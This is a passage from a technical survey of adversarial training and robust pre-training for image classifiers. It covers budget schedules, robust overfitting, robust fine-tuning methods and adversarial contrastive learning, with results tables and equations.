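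The sudden switch at epoch 12 is more surprising, because the network had already learned to recognise the cars. The full budget destroyed that ability, and the network didn't recover. Learning the task first is therefore not enough, and the budget must rise gradually when the switch comes this late. A sudden switch at epoch 5 did less harm. That network ended at 64.2% clean and 29.5% robust accuracy, about the same as with the full budget throughout.

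In this table, reaching the full budget at epoch 25 raises robust accuracy by 5.4 points over the main schedule but lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points. An earlier rise might also reduce the losses on Dogs, but the published variations of the schedule were tested only on Cars.

Ngnawé and colleagues offer an automatic version for new datasets, where the right turning points are unknown. It starts the rise when validation accuracy stops improving and continues it until the end of training. On Aircraft at 4/255, this gave Swin-B 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, close to the results with fixed turning points.

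### Why ImageNet and the small datasets differ

The collapse at epoch 12 is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' explanation for the gain on ImageNet. Their networks also started adversarial training with a low clean loss on the task and were trained at the full budget from the start, but they trained successfully. A low clean loss may help, but it can't be sufficient by itself.

The learning rate might account for the difference. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training with a low learning rate and raised it to its peak over ten epochs, so the first strong attacks caused only small changes to the weights. The sudden switch on Cars applied the full budget while the learning rate was still close to its peak. Neither group varied the learning rate and the budget separately, so this explanation is untested.

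Cars and ImageNet also differ in size. Cars has roughly 8,000 training images, so 25 epochs amount to about 200,000 images, less than a sixth of an ImageNet epoch. A delay lasting the same number of images on ImageNet would end within the first epoch and hardly affect a 50-epoch run. This is also untested, because detecting such a delay would require measurements within the first ImageNet epoch.

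Training can still succeed on a small dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues also trained Swin-B on Imagenette, which is about as small as Cars. With a fixed budget of 4/255, the model reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy. Using the schedule instead raised these figures by only 1.5 and 0.4 points. Imagenette has only ten classes, so it has many more images per class than Cars, and the backbone had already learned all ten in pre-training.

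The task evidently matters too. Caltech's everyday objects are easier to tell apart than aircraft variants, which may differ only in fuselage length or number of windows. Ngnawé and colleagues found that difficulty also depends on the backbone. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, ViT-B was more accurate on dogs than on birds, while the reverse was true for Swin-B. Their datasets differ in size, number of classes and similarity to ImageNet, so the results can't separate the effects of these factors.

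There is better evidence that the backbone's lack of robustness contributes to the failure. With the same fixed budget of 4/255 on Aircraft, Swin-B reached 7.7% clean accuracy from an ordinary pre-trained backbone and 74.0% from an adversarially pre-trained one. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two backbones come from different training recipes, but the gap is very large. The result is also consistent with *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which argues for starting from robust backbones.

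The final layer is the least explored difference. On ImageNet, the pre-trained classifier's final layer is already suitable because the classes stay the same. On a new task, the layer starts with random weights, which can distort the pre-trained features even in ordinary fine-tuning. Strong attacks might make this worse. But the schedule that raised attack strength steadily from epoch 0 also started with a random layer, and it still reached 82.3% clean accuracy on Cars, so a random layer needn't be harmful if the early attacks are weak. A direct test would compare runs that train the final layer first with runs that don't, using an ordinary backbone and a fixed budget in both. Hua and colleagues compared ways of initialising the layer, but only on adversarially pre-trained backbones.

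## Adversarial pre-training with labels

In adversarial pre-training with labels, a developer adversarially trains a network on a large labelled dataset and then adapts it to a smaller task. This pre-training takes several times as much compute as ordinary pre-training, but the network already resists small perturbations when adaptation begins. That may be why Swin-B learned the Aircraft dataset much better after adversarial pre-training than after ordinary pre-training.

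Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on particular images and classes. The new task has different images and classes, so it isn't obvious that robustness should carry over.

### Why robustness can transfer

The reason lies in the split between the backbone $g$ and the final layer $h$. Suppose that no permitted perturbation of an image $x$ moves its representation by more than a distance $r$:

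$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le r \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The final layer gives class $j$ the score $w_j^\top g(x) + b_j$. If an attack can move the features $g(x)$ by at most $r$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can reduce the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $j$ by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|_2\, r$. If the lead is 3, the distance between the two weight vectors is 2 and $r$ is 1, the lead stays at 1 or more, so the attack cannot make the model choose class $j$ over $y$. If $r$ is 10, the lead could fall by as much as 20, so the bound no longer rules out a successful attack.

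The condition on $r$ doesn't involve labels. A backbone that meets it on photographs of aircraft is robust with any final layer that separates the aircraft widely enough, even if the backbone was trained on photographs of terriers. Only experiments can show whether a backbone meets the condition on unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning changes $g$, which can also cause a backbone to stop meeting the condition.

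### From ImageNet to CIFAR

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika tested this transfer on small images. They adversarially pre-trained a WRN-28-10 (a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width) on Downsampled ImageNet, which has ImageNet's 1,000 classes at CIFAR's resolution of 32×32 pixels. They then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001.

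The comparison network had the same architecture but started from random weights and was trained adversarially for 100 epochs. Training used a ten-step attack and testing used PGD-20, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD-20 | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
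| Adversarial, random start | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. An earlier paper by other researchers had argued that pre-training only speeds up training, and that a network starting from random weights catches up if trained for long enough. The gains in robust accuracy don't fit that argument, although the clean accuracies do.

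Hendrycks and colleagues also froze the pre-trained backbone and adversarially trained only the final layer. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than adversarially training the whole network from random weights. A final layer can't make an unstable representation stable, so the backbone's representation of CIFAR images must already have been fairly stable.

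Most of the benefit of adversarial pre-training on ImageNet doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When 153 related classes were removed from Downsampled ImageNet and the experiment was repeated with a narrower network, a WRN-40-2, robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower than with pre-training on all the classes. This was a quick check with one pair of networks.

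The choice of attack in pre-training mattered more. An untargeted attack pushes the image towards any wrong class, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-training with targeted attacks, or with none, gave no substantial robustness. They don't explain why targeted attacks failed. One possibility is that targeted attacks are much weaker, because changing the prediction from a terrier to a teapot is harder than changing it to another breed of terrier, so the network learns too little robustness from them.

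The amount of fine-tuning may explain why pre-training without attacks failed here, while the transformers that Mo and colleagues pre-trained in the same way became much more robust. Mo and colleagues trained adversarially for 40 epochs, long enough to build robustness in a backbone that had none. Five epochs with a small learning rate may be enough only to adapt existing robustness.

### Robust overfitting

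The comparison network was trained from random weights. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, such networks resisted attacks on 100% of their CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% of the test images, a gap that researchers didn't yet understand well.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that much of this gap appears late in training. They trained networks with PGD and recorded robust test accuracy after each epoch. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise during the fall, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

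The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates under PGD to accuracies, in per cent.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even when the training attack is strong. It causes robust test accuracy to fall with longer training, whereas in ordinary deep learning longer training tends to improve test accuracy or leave it unchanged.

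A simple remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Using 1,000 validation images, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, almost the same as the 53.3% of its best epoch on the test set. Penalties on large weights and extra image augmentation did not significantly improve on early stopping, whether used alone or combined with it. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, did so, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

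Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. An early-stopped WRN-28-10 trained with plain PGD reached 57.7% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for the published TRADES model, which also came from an early checkpoint. Much of the apparent progress since plain adversarial training had come from comparing new methods with an overfitted baseline.

### How much of the pre-training gain remains

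Early stopping without pre-training also roughly matches the result of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their pre-trained network reached 57.4% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture without pre-training, stopped early, and reached 57.7% under an attack with the same number of steps.

That comparison slightly favours early stopping because Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the test set, although their validation experiment suggests that this adds little to the accuracy. Under their slightly stronger version of PGD, the accuracy was 56.8%. Even so, hardly any of the original 11.6-point gain remains.

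AutoAttack gives a better comparison, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports it for both kinds of start. This paper links robust overfitting to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the adversarial loss. Its remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\,\max_{v}\; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

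Here $\rho$ is the adversarial training loss, $w$ are the weights, $v$ is a perturbation of the weights, and $\gamma$ is the maximum size of $v$ relative to the layer. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the best checkpoint for each attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, random start | 86.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
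| TRADES, random start | 84.7 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 87.9 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

AutoAttack lowers the pre-trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so the 2019 robustness figure was not due to weak testing. The main problem was the baseline used for comparison. Adversarial pre-training improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points over a randomly initialised network at its best checkpoint, or by 3.4 points if both use AWP. The randomly initialised networks had 34 layers instead of 28, so the gain might be somewhat larger at equal size.

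More of the gain seems to remain on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The pre-trained network's 33.5% is 5.4 points above Rice and colleagues' best epoch and 9.2 points above the original baseline. This comparison is less exact because the attacks may differ in strength and the networks in size. A larger benefit on CIFAR-100 would make sense, since it has only 500 training images per class, compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000.

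The pre-trained result still has some value once early stopping is taken into account. A fine-tuning run of five epochs leaves little time for robust overfitting, so pre-training may help partly by making a short run sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about training on wrong labels, which a network starts to memorise if it trains for too long.

### How fine-tuning loses robustness

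A robust backbone is useful only if adaptation doesn't destroy its robustness. Hua and colleagues measured how much survives in ViT-B and Swin-B backbones that had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods that train only a small number of weights:

- Adapters add small trainable modules to each layer.
- LoRA adds a trainable low-rank matrix to some of the frozen weight matrices.
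- Bias tuning trains only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.
- Visual prompt tuning adds a few trainable vectors to the input of each layer.

All four methods also train the new final layer. Hua and colleagues ran each method with and without attacks during fine-tuning. Any robustness that remains after fine-tuning without attacks must come mainly from the backbone.

For Swin-B on Caltech256, ordinary full fine-tuning kept only about 1% of the robust accuracy that adversarial full fine-tuning achieved. Visual prompt tuning kept about 22%, and linear probing about 87%. So updating all the weights without adversarial training removed almost all the robustness gained from adversarial pre-training on ImageNet.

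Linear probing preserves robustness because it keeps the backbone frozen, but the backbone then can't adapt to a new kind of image. On CIFAR-10, adversarial linear probing of Swin-B gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 37.3% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, while adversarial full fine-tuning gave 93.0% and 59.1%. On Caltech256, whose photographs are more like ImageNet's, linear probing was better on both measures, with 81.8% and 54.5% against 77.4% and 49.1% for full fine-tuning.

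Hua and colleagues looked for a way to predict which method would win. They compared linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT), once for clean accuracy without attacks in training and once for robust accuracy with them:

$$\mathrm{acc}^T = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{ordinary}}) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{ordinary}})}{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{ordinary}})}, \qquad
\mathrm{rob}^T = \frac{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{adversarial}}) - \mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adversarial}})}{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adversarial}})}.$$

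Across 51 models, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.896. A developer could therefore start by comparing ordinary linear probing with ordinary full fine-tuning on clean images. If linear probing does as well, adversarial linear probing will probably do well too. But the models cover only five datasets, with different training settings for each, so the evidence that this rule will hold on a new dataset is weaker than the correlation suggests.

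The backbone's robustness matters even more to these restricted methods than to full fine-tuning. Even with training on attacked images, none of them exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256 when they started from an ordinary backbone. Adversarial linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech256 and CIFAR-10. CLIP's much larger pre-training dataset didn't help. If most of the weights are frozen, adversarial fine-tuning can't fix a representation that the attack can change freely.

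### Robust Linear Initialization

Linear probing before full fine-tuning limits the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. Hua and colleagues apply this remedy to adversarial robustness. Their method, Robust Linear Initialization, has three steps:

1. Take an adversarially pre-trained backbone and attach a new final layer.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the final layer on attacked images.
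3. Unfreeze the backbone and adversarially fine-tune all the weights, starting from the final layer of step 2.

Both training stages use PGD-7 with a budget of 8/255, and early stopping on a validation set guards against robust overfitting. The table shows how the method affects full fine-tuning of Swin-B, with results in per cent. AutoAttack (AA) uses a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others.

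| Dataset | Random layer: clean | Random layer: PGD-10, 8/255 | Random layer: AA | Robust layer: clean | Robust layer: PGD-10, 8/255 | Robust layer: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 94.2 | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Caltech256 | 77.4 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 83.8 | 55.4 | 70.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 70.8 | 31.6 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 32.0 | 52.1 |
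| Dogs | 65.9 | 24.8 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 45.6 | 73.5 |
| Average | 76.3 | 40.0 | 48.3 | 84.0 | 46.3 | 57.0 |

Every result improves, but much of the average gain comes from the Dogs dataset. Without it, the average gain under AutoAttack falls from 8.7 points to 3.1. Dogs is also an unusual test of transfer, because its photographs come from ImageNet and its 120 breeds are ImageNet classes. The backbone had already learned to recognise these breeds robustly, so the main risk was that it would lose this ability.

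The third step, full fine-tuning, seems to have added almost nothing on Dogs. Adversarial linear probing alone gave the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy as the complete method, presumably because early stopping kept weights very close to those from step 2. On CIFAR-10, however, the complete method's accuracy under PGD-10 was 23.6 points higher than that of linear probing, so most of the robustness there came from full fine-tuning.

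Robust Linear Initialization helps less with fine-tuning methods that change few weights, because these methods distort the backbone less. Averaged over full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, it raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.44 points. On the bird dataset, however, it lowered robust accuracy for adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, with bias tuning falling from 29.9% to 25.7%.

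Initialising the final layer with ordinary linear probing gives part of the benefit with less computation. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning from this layer reached 83.2% clean accuracy, almost as high as from a robust layer. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 52.9%, compared with 49.1% from a random layer and 55.4% from a robust one. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost no extra robustness. The full method is considerably slower than starting with a random layer because it trains on attacks twice, though a one-step attack such as FGSM could speed up the extra stage.

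Robustness inherited from pre-training also depends on the perturbation budget used in pre-training, which was 4/255 here. On Dogs, adversarial linear probing reached 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than any other method that started with a random final layer. At 8/255 it reached 30.9%, less than bias tuning's 35.9%. If a model must withstand a larger budget than its backbone was pre-trained with, some of that robustness still has to come from fine-tuning.

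Two earlier methods are also designed to preserve robustness during fine-tuning. TWINS keeps the statistics of the pre-training data separate from those of the new task by running two sets of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. AutoLoRA adds a low-rank branch to the network so that the clean and adversarial objectives interfere less with each other. Hua and colleagues list average accuracies under PGD-10 of 36.4% for TWINS and 39.3% for AutoLoRA, but both results come from ResNet-50. Swin-B reached 40.0% with a random final layer and no special method, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

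### Larger datasets, and text

Because the pre-training dataset is large, most of the compute for the attack is used in the first stage. AdvXL (Wang et al., 2024) therefore uses lightweight, large-scale adversarial pre-training for most of the training, followed by a short stage at full strength. Like a short fine-tuning run, this approach relies on the idea that the last part of training can strengthen robustness the network already has.

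Language models need another kind of attack, because nobody can change a word by 4/255. A language model first converts each word or part of a word to a list of numbers, called its embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, use this in a method called ALUM. With $x$ for the embeddings of a text and $y$ for the correct answer, the loss is

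$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f(x;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

As in TRADES, the second term penalises predictions that change under attack. In pre-training, $y$ is a word hidden from the model, so ALUM needs no human labels at this stage. ALUM takes one attack step per update and starts only after a period of ordinary pre-training. An adversarial update takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

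Liu and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT for a million steps, with ALUM in the second half. To make the comparison fair, they trained ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ALUM model scored 90.8 on the reading test SQuAD, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the longer-trained BERT scored 89.6. On Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages, the ALUM model scored 60.4 and the longer-trained BERT scored 56.2.

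Accuracy on normal text therefore rose along with accuracy on difficult text, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data may reduce this trade-off, or that perturbing embeddings produces more natural changes than perturbing pixels. The two kinds of robustness are also hard to compare, because every model is tested on the same misleading sentences, while PGD searches for the perturbation that most harms a particular model.

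### Can developers pay for adversarial training once?

If robustness transferred without further adversarial training, one organisation could pay for adversarial pre-training and everyone else could adapt the model cheaply. This is difficult with fine-tuning, which changes the weights that make the model robust. In-context learning avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The transformer infers the task from a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, which it receives with the input to classify.

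Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that this can work in a simplified setting. Each task has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and its inputs are vectors of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

Every task has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and only the random rotation $U$ changes. The transformer receives $N$ unattacked demonstrations, then classifies an input that the attacker may have moved by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Adversarial pre-training minimises the worst-case loss over $T$ such tasks.

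For a known task, the most robust classifier possible is linear, with weights

$$w = U(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The second equation sets $\tau$, which is zero without an attack and grows with the attack budget. If the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, its weight is $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. Without an attack, a feature with a tiny mean can have a large weight if its variance is small enough. As $\tau$ grows, the classifier relies more on features with large means, which are harder for an attacker to reverse.

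To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. If the attacker can move an input by 0.51, then $\tau = 1$.

| Classifier | Weights of the two features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack ($\tau=0$) | 1 and 10 | 92% | 1% |
| Best under attack ($\tau=1$) | 0.5 and 0.1 | 85% | 69% |

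The first classifier depends mainly on the tiny feature, as a network might rely on a faint brightness pattern to tell cats from dogs. The second nearly ignores it and loses 7 points of clean accuracy. Each classifier is the best possible for its purpose, so more data can't remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Kumano proves that it can persist in the transformer even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations.

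The transformer in the proof uses linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of averages over the demonstrations. With suitable weights and many demonstrations, $L$ layers can therefore build combinations of $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$, rotated to fit the task. The robust classifier is a combination of the first $r$ of these vectors, where $r$ is roughly the number of different variances among the features that help to predict the class, so the proof requires at least $r$ layers, or two in the example above.

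With enough layers and an attack too small to cancel the mean completely, the adversarially pre-trained transformer's robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The excess error of an adversarially pre-trained transformer disappears as the numbers of pre-training tasks and demonstrations both increase, without new attacks or changes to the weights. An ordinarily pre-trained transformer keeps a fixed excess error whenever there is an attack and $r$ is at least 2, however much data it has. An earlier 2026 paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki reached a weaker result for a single layer. It bounded the average margin under attack, which can be high even if a classifier gets many inputs wrong.

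The assumption that tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is restrictive, because a real new task may have different strong features. Under this assumption, the transformer can learn in pre-training which features are strong and which are fragile, and it needs the demonstrations only to learn how the new task rotates them. The main theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training finds them covers only a two-layer model with a single trainable matrix. Robust prediction can also need more demonstrations. For the same fixed excess error, one demonstration is enough without an attack, but the number needed under attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

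Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on real images. In each task, the model had to distinguish two classes it hadn't seen in pre-training, given 50 demonstrations of each. The attack changed a compressed version of the image to be classified, made of its principal components, but not the demonstrations. On Caltech256, adversarial pre-training raised average accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The Tiny ImageNet model gained very little useful robustness, because with two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack.

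## Pretext tasks and contrastive learning with adversarial examples

Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet relies on more than a million labels, because the attack works by raising the classification loss, which can't be computed without them. A network can also train on unlabelled images, using a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Researchers call this a pretext task, because its answers have no use outside training. The pretext task's loss also has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can raise it in the same way.

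### Rotations, jigsaws and missing patches

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially pre-trained networks on three pretext tasks:

- **Rotation:** a program turns the image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and the network predicts the angle.
- **Jigsaw:** the program cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network predicts the permutation.
- **Selfie:** the program hides some patches, and the network picks the patch that belongs in a given gap.

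All three are classification tasks whose labels the program generates, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Adversarial training works as before, with the pretext task's loss in place of the usual classification loss.

In the rotation task, PGD might perturb an upright picture of a horse until the network classifies it as upside down. The network then trains on the perturbed picture with the label "upright".

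Chen and colleagues initialised the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 with the pre-trained weights and the rest with random weights, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. Pre-training also used CIFAR-10 images, so it added no new data. The same network trained adversarially from random weights reached 84.72% clean accuracy and 47.22% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial Selfie pre-training raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.83 points.

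They also pre-trained on the same tasks without attacks. The table compares the two versions after full adversarial fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary pre-training: clean | Ordinary pre-training: PGD-20 | Adversarial pre-training: clean | Adversarial pre-training: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 85.6 | 50.4 | 86.0 | 51.1 |
| Rotation | 86.7 | 51.0 | 85.7 | 50.4 |
| Jigsaw | 85.2 | 50.9 | 84.5 | 49.6 |

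Adversarial attacks during pre-training improved results slightly with Selfie and worsened them with the other two tasks. Ordinary Selfie pre-training provided 3.2 points of the 3.83-point gain. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attacks in rotation pre-training with random noise, the fine-tuned network reached 51.3%, the best result of any single task. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from pre-training itself rather than from the attacks.

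Robust overfitting in the baseline may have inflated even that gain. Chen and colleagues chose each network's checkpoint by its clean accuracy. For the randomly initialised network this was epoch 99 of 100, long after the last cut in the learning rate at epoch 50, while the pre-trained networks' checkpoints came from epochs 45 to 60. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, instead chose checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images, and found that adversarial Selfie pre-training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 49.4% to 49.8%. They used a smaller network and the TRADES loss, so this isn't an exact repeat, but the result suggests that much of the original gain depended on the choice of checkpoint.

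The attacks did matter when the pre-trained blocks stayed frozen. Training only the later blocks on attacked images gave 45.1% robust accuracy after adversarial rotation pre-training, 37.7% after Selfie and 32.6% after Jigsaw. Full fine-tuning on unattacked images reduced all three to 0%, much as it removed the robustness of Hua and colleagues' ImageNet backbones.

### Combining the three tasks

Chen and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on different tasks had partly different weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for the Selfie network fooled it 49% of the time but the rotation and jigsaw networks only 39% of the time, and often on different images.

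They tried to exploit this in pre-training by giving one backbone three output branches, one per task, and attacking all three losses. An extra term encourages the tasks' gradients with respect to the image to point in different directions, so that one perturbation is less likely to harm them all. If $G$ is the matrix whose columns are the three gradients, each scaled to length 1, the term is

$$\log\det(G^\top G).$$

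The extra term is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and falls as they become more alike. Using it raised robust accuracy after fine-tuning to 52.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.0%. Without it, the combination was less robust than Selfie alone.

A simpler ensemble, which averaged the predictions of the three separately fine-tuned networks, did better. It reached 86.0% clean and 54.6% robust accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 3.59 points higher than the Selfie network's. But this compares three networks with one, and averaging several networks often helps regardless of their starting weights.

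### Attacking the contrastive loss

Contrastive learning looks better suited to robustness than a jigsaw task because it already trains the network to give similar representations to two views of the same image. An adversarial perturbation can serve as another way to alter a view.

Let $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ be two randomly augmented views of an image $x$. The contrastive loss $\ell_{\text{CL}}$ is, as before, the negative logarithm of a fraction. Every other view in the batch has a term $e^{\,\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$, which grows with its similarity to the view in question, and the fraction is the partner's term divided by the sum of all the terms. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible:

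$$\delta^\ast = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \ell_{\text{CL}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\; t'(x)\big).$$

PGD can approximate this as usual. The perturbation can raise the loss by moving the view away from its partner or towards another image.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and a view of a dog has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two other images. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.71 and the loss, which is calculated without class labels, is 0.34. If an attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to one of the other images to 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.48. The network would now match the dog with the wrong image.

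Some methods called "adversarial" mainly aim to learn better features for ordinary tasks, not to resist perturbed images. In their survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, Qi and Shah (2022) distinguish such methods from attacks on images. One example is AdCo, which adjusts a stored set of competing representations so that they are harder to tell from the true partner.

### RoCL and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack

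*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) builds Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL) on this attack. RoCL makes two views of each image, perturbs one of them, and trains the network to treat the perturbed copy as another positive example for the original views.

"Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning" pre-trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then trained only a final layer on clean images. Under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255, accuracy was 0.6% with ordinary contrastive pre-training (SimCLR) and 40.3% with RoCL, the paper's method, which adds adversarial examples to contrastive pre-training. Training the final layer on attacked images raised RoCL's accuracy to 47.7%, compared with 44.5% for the paper's supervised adversarial training.

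*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later tested RoCL with AutoAttack. With a final layer trained on clean images, RoCL kept 39.5% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 28.4% under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues had checked their result by running PGD for 100 steps, but this lowered accuracy by only half a point and did not reveal the weakness. Their other comparisons, including a large advantage over supervised training against $\ell_1$ attacks, also used gradient attacks and may also overstate RoCL's robustness.

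### Adversarial Contrastive Learning

Jiang and colleagues asked which views to attack. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), has three variants. Adversarial-to-adversarial perturbs both views, adversarial-to-standard perturbs one, and dual stream computes one contrastive loss on the clean pair and another on the perturbed pair and adds them:

$$\ell_{\text{ACL}} = \ell_{\text{CL}}\big(t(x),\,t'(x);\;\theta, b\big) + \ell_{\text{CL}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x)+\delta';\;\theta, b_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

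The two terms share the weights $\theta$ but use separate batch-normalisation parameters, $b$ and $b_{\text{adv}}$. A layer's outputs can have quite different means and variances for attacked and clean images, so a single set of statistics describes neither group well.

The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pre-trained for 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack and then adversarially fine-tuned for 25 epochs with TRADES.

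| Starting weights | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.9 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary contrastive (SimCLR) | 81.6 | 50.0 |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.8 | 52.1 |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.2 | 52.8 |
| ACL, dual stream, shared normalisation | 73.2 | 40.1 |

Adding attacks to contrastive pre-training on the same images, as dual-stream ACL does, raises robustness by 2.9 points and slightly improves clean accuracy. Attacking both views without a clean pair adds almost no robustness and lowers clean accuracy, perhaps because the network has no easy version of the task from which to learn good features. Shared normalisation is worse than no pre-training.

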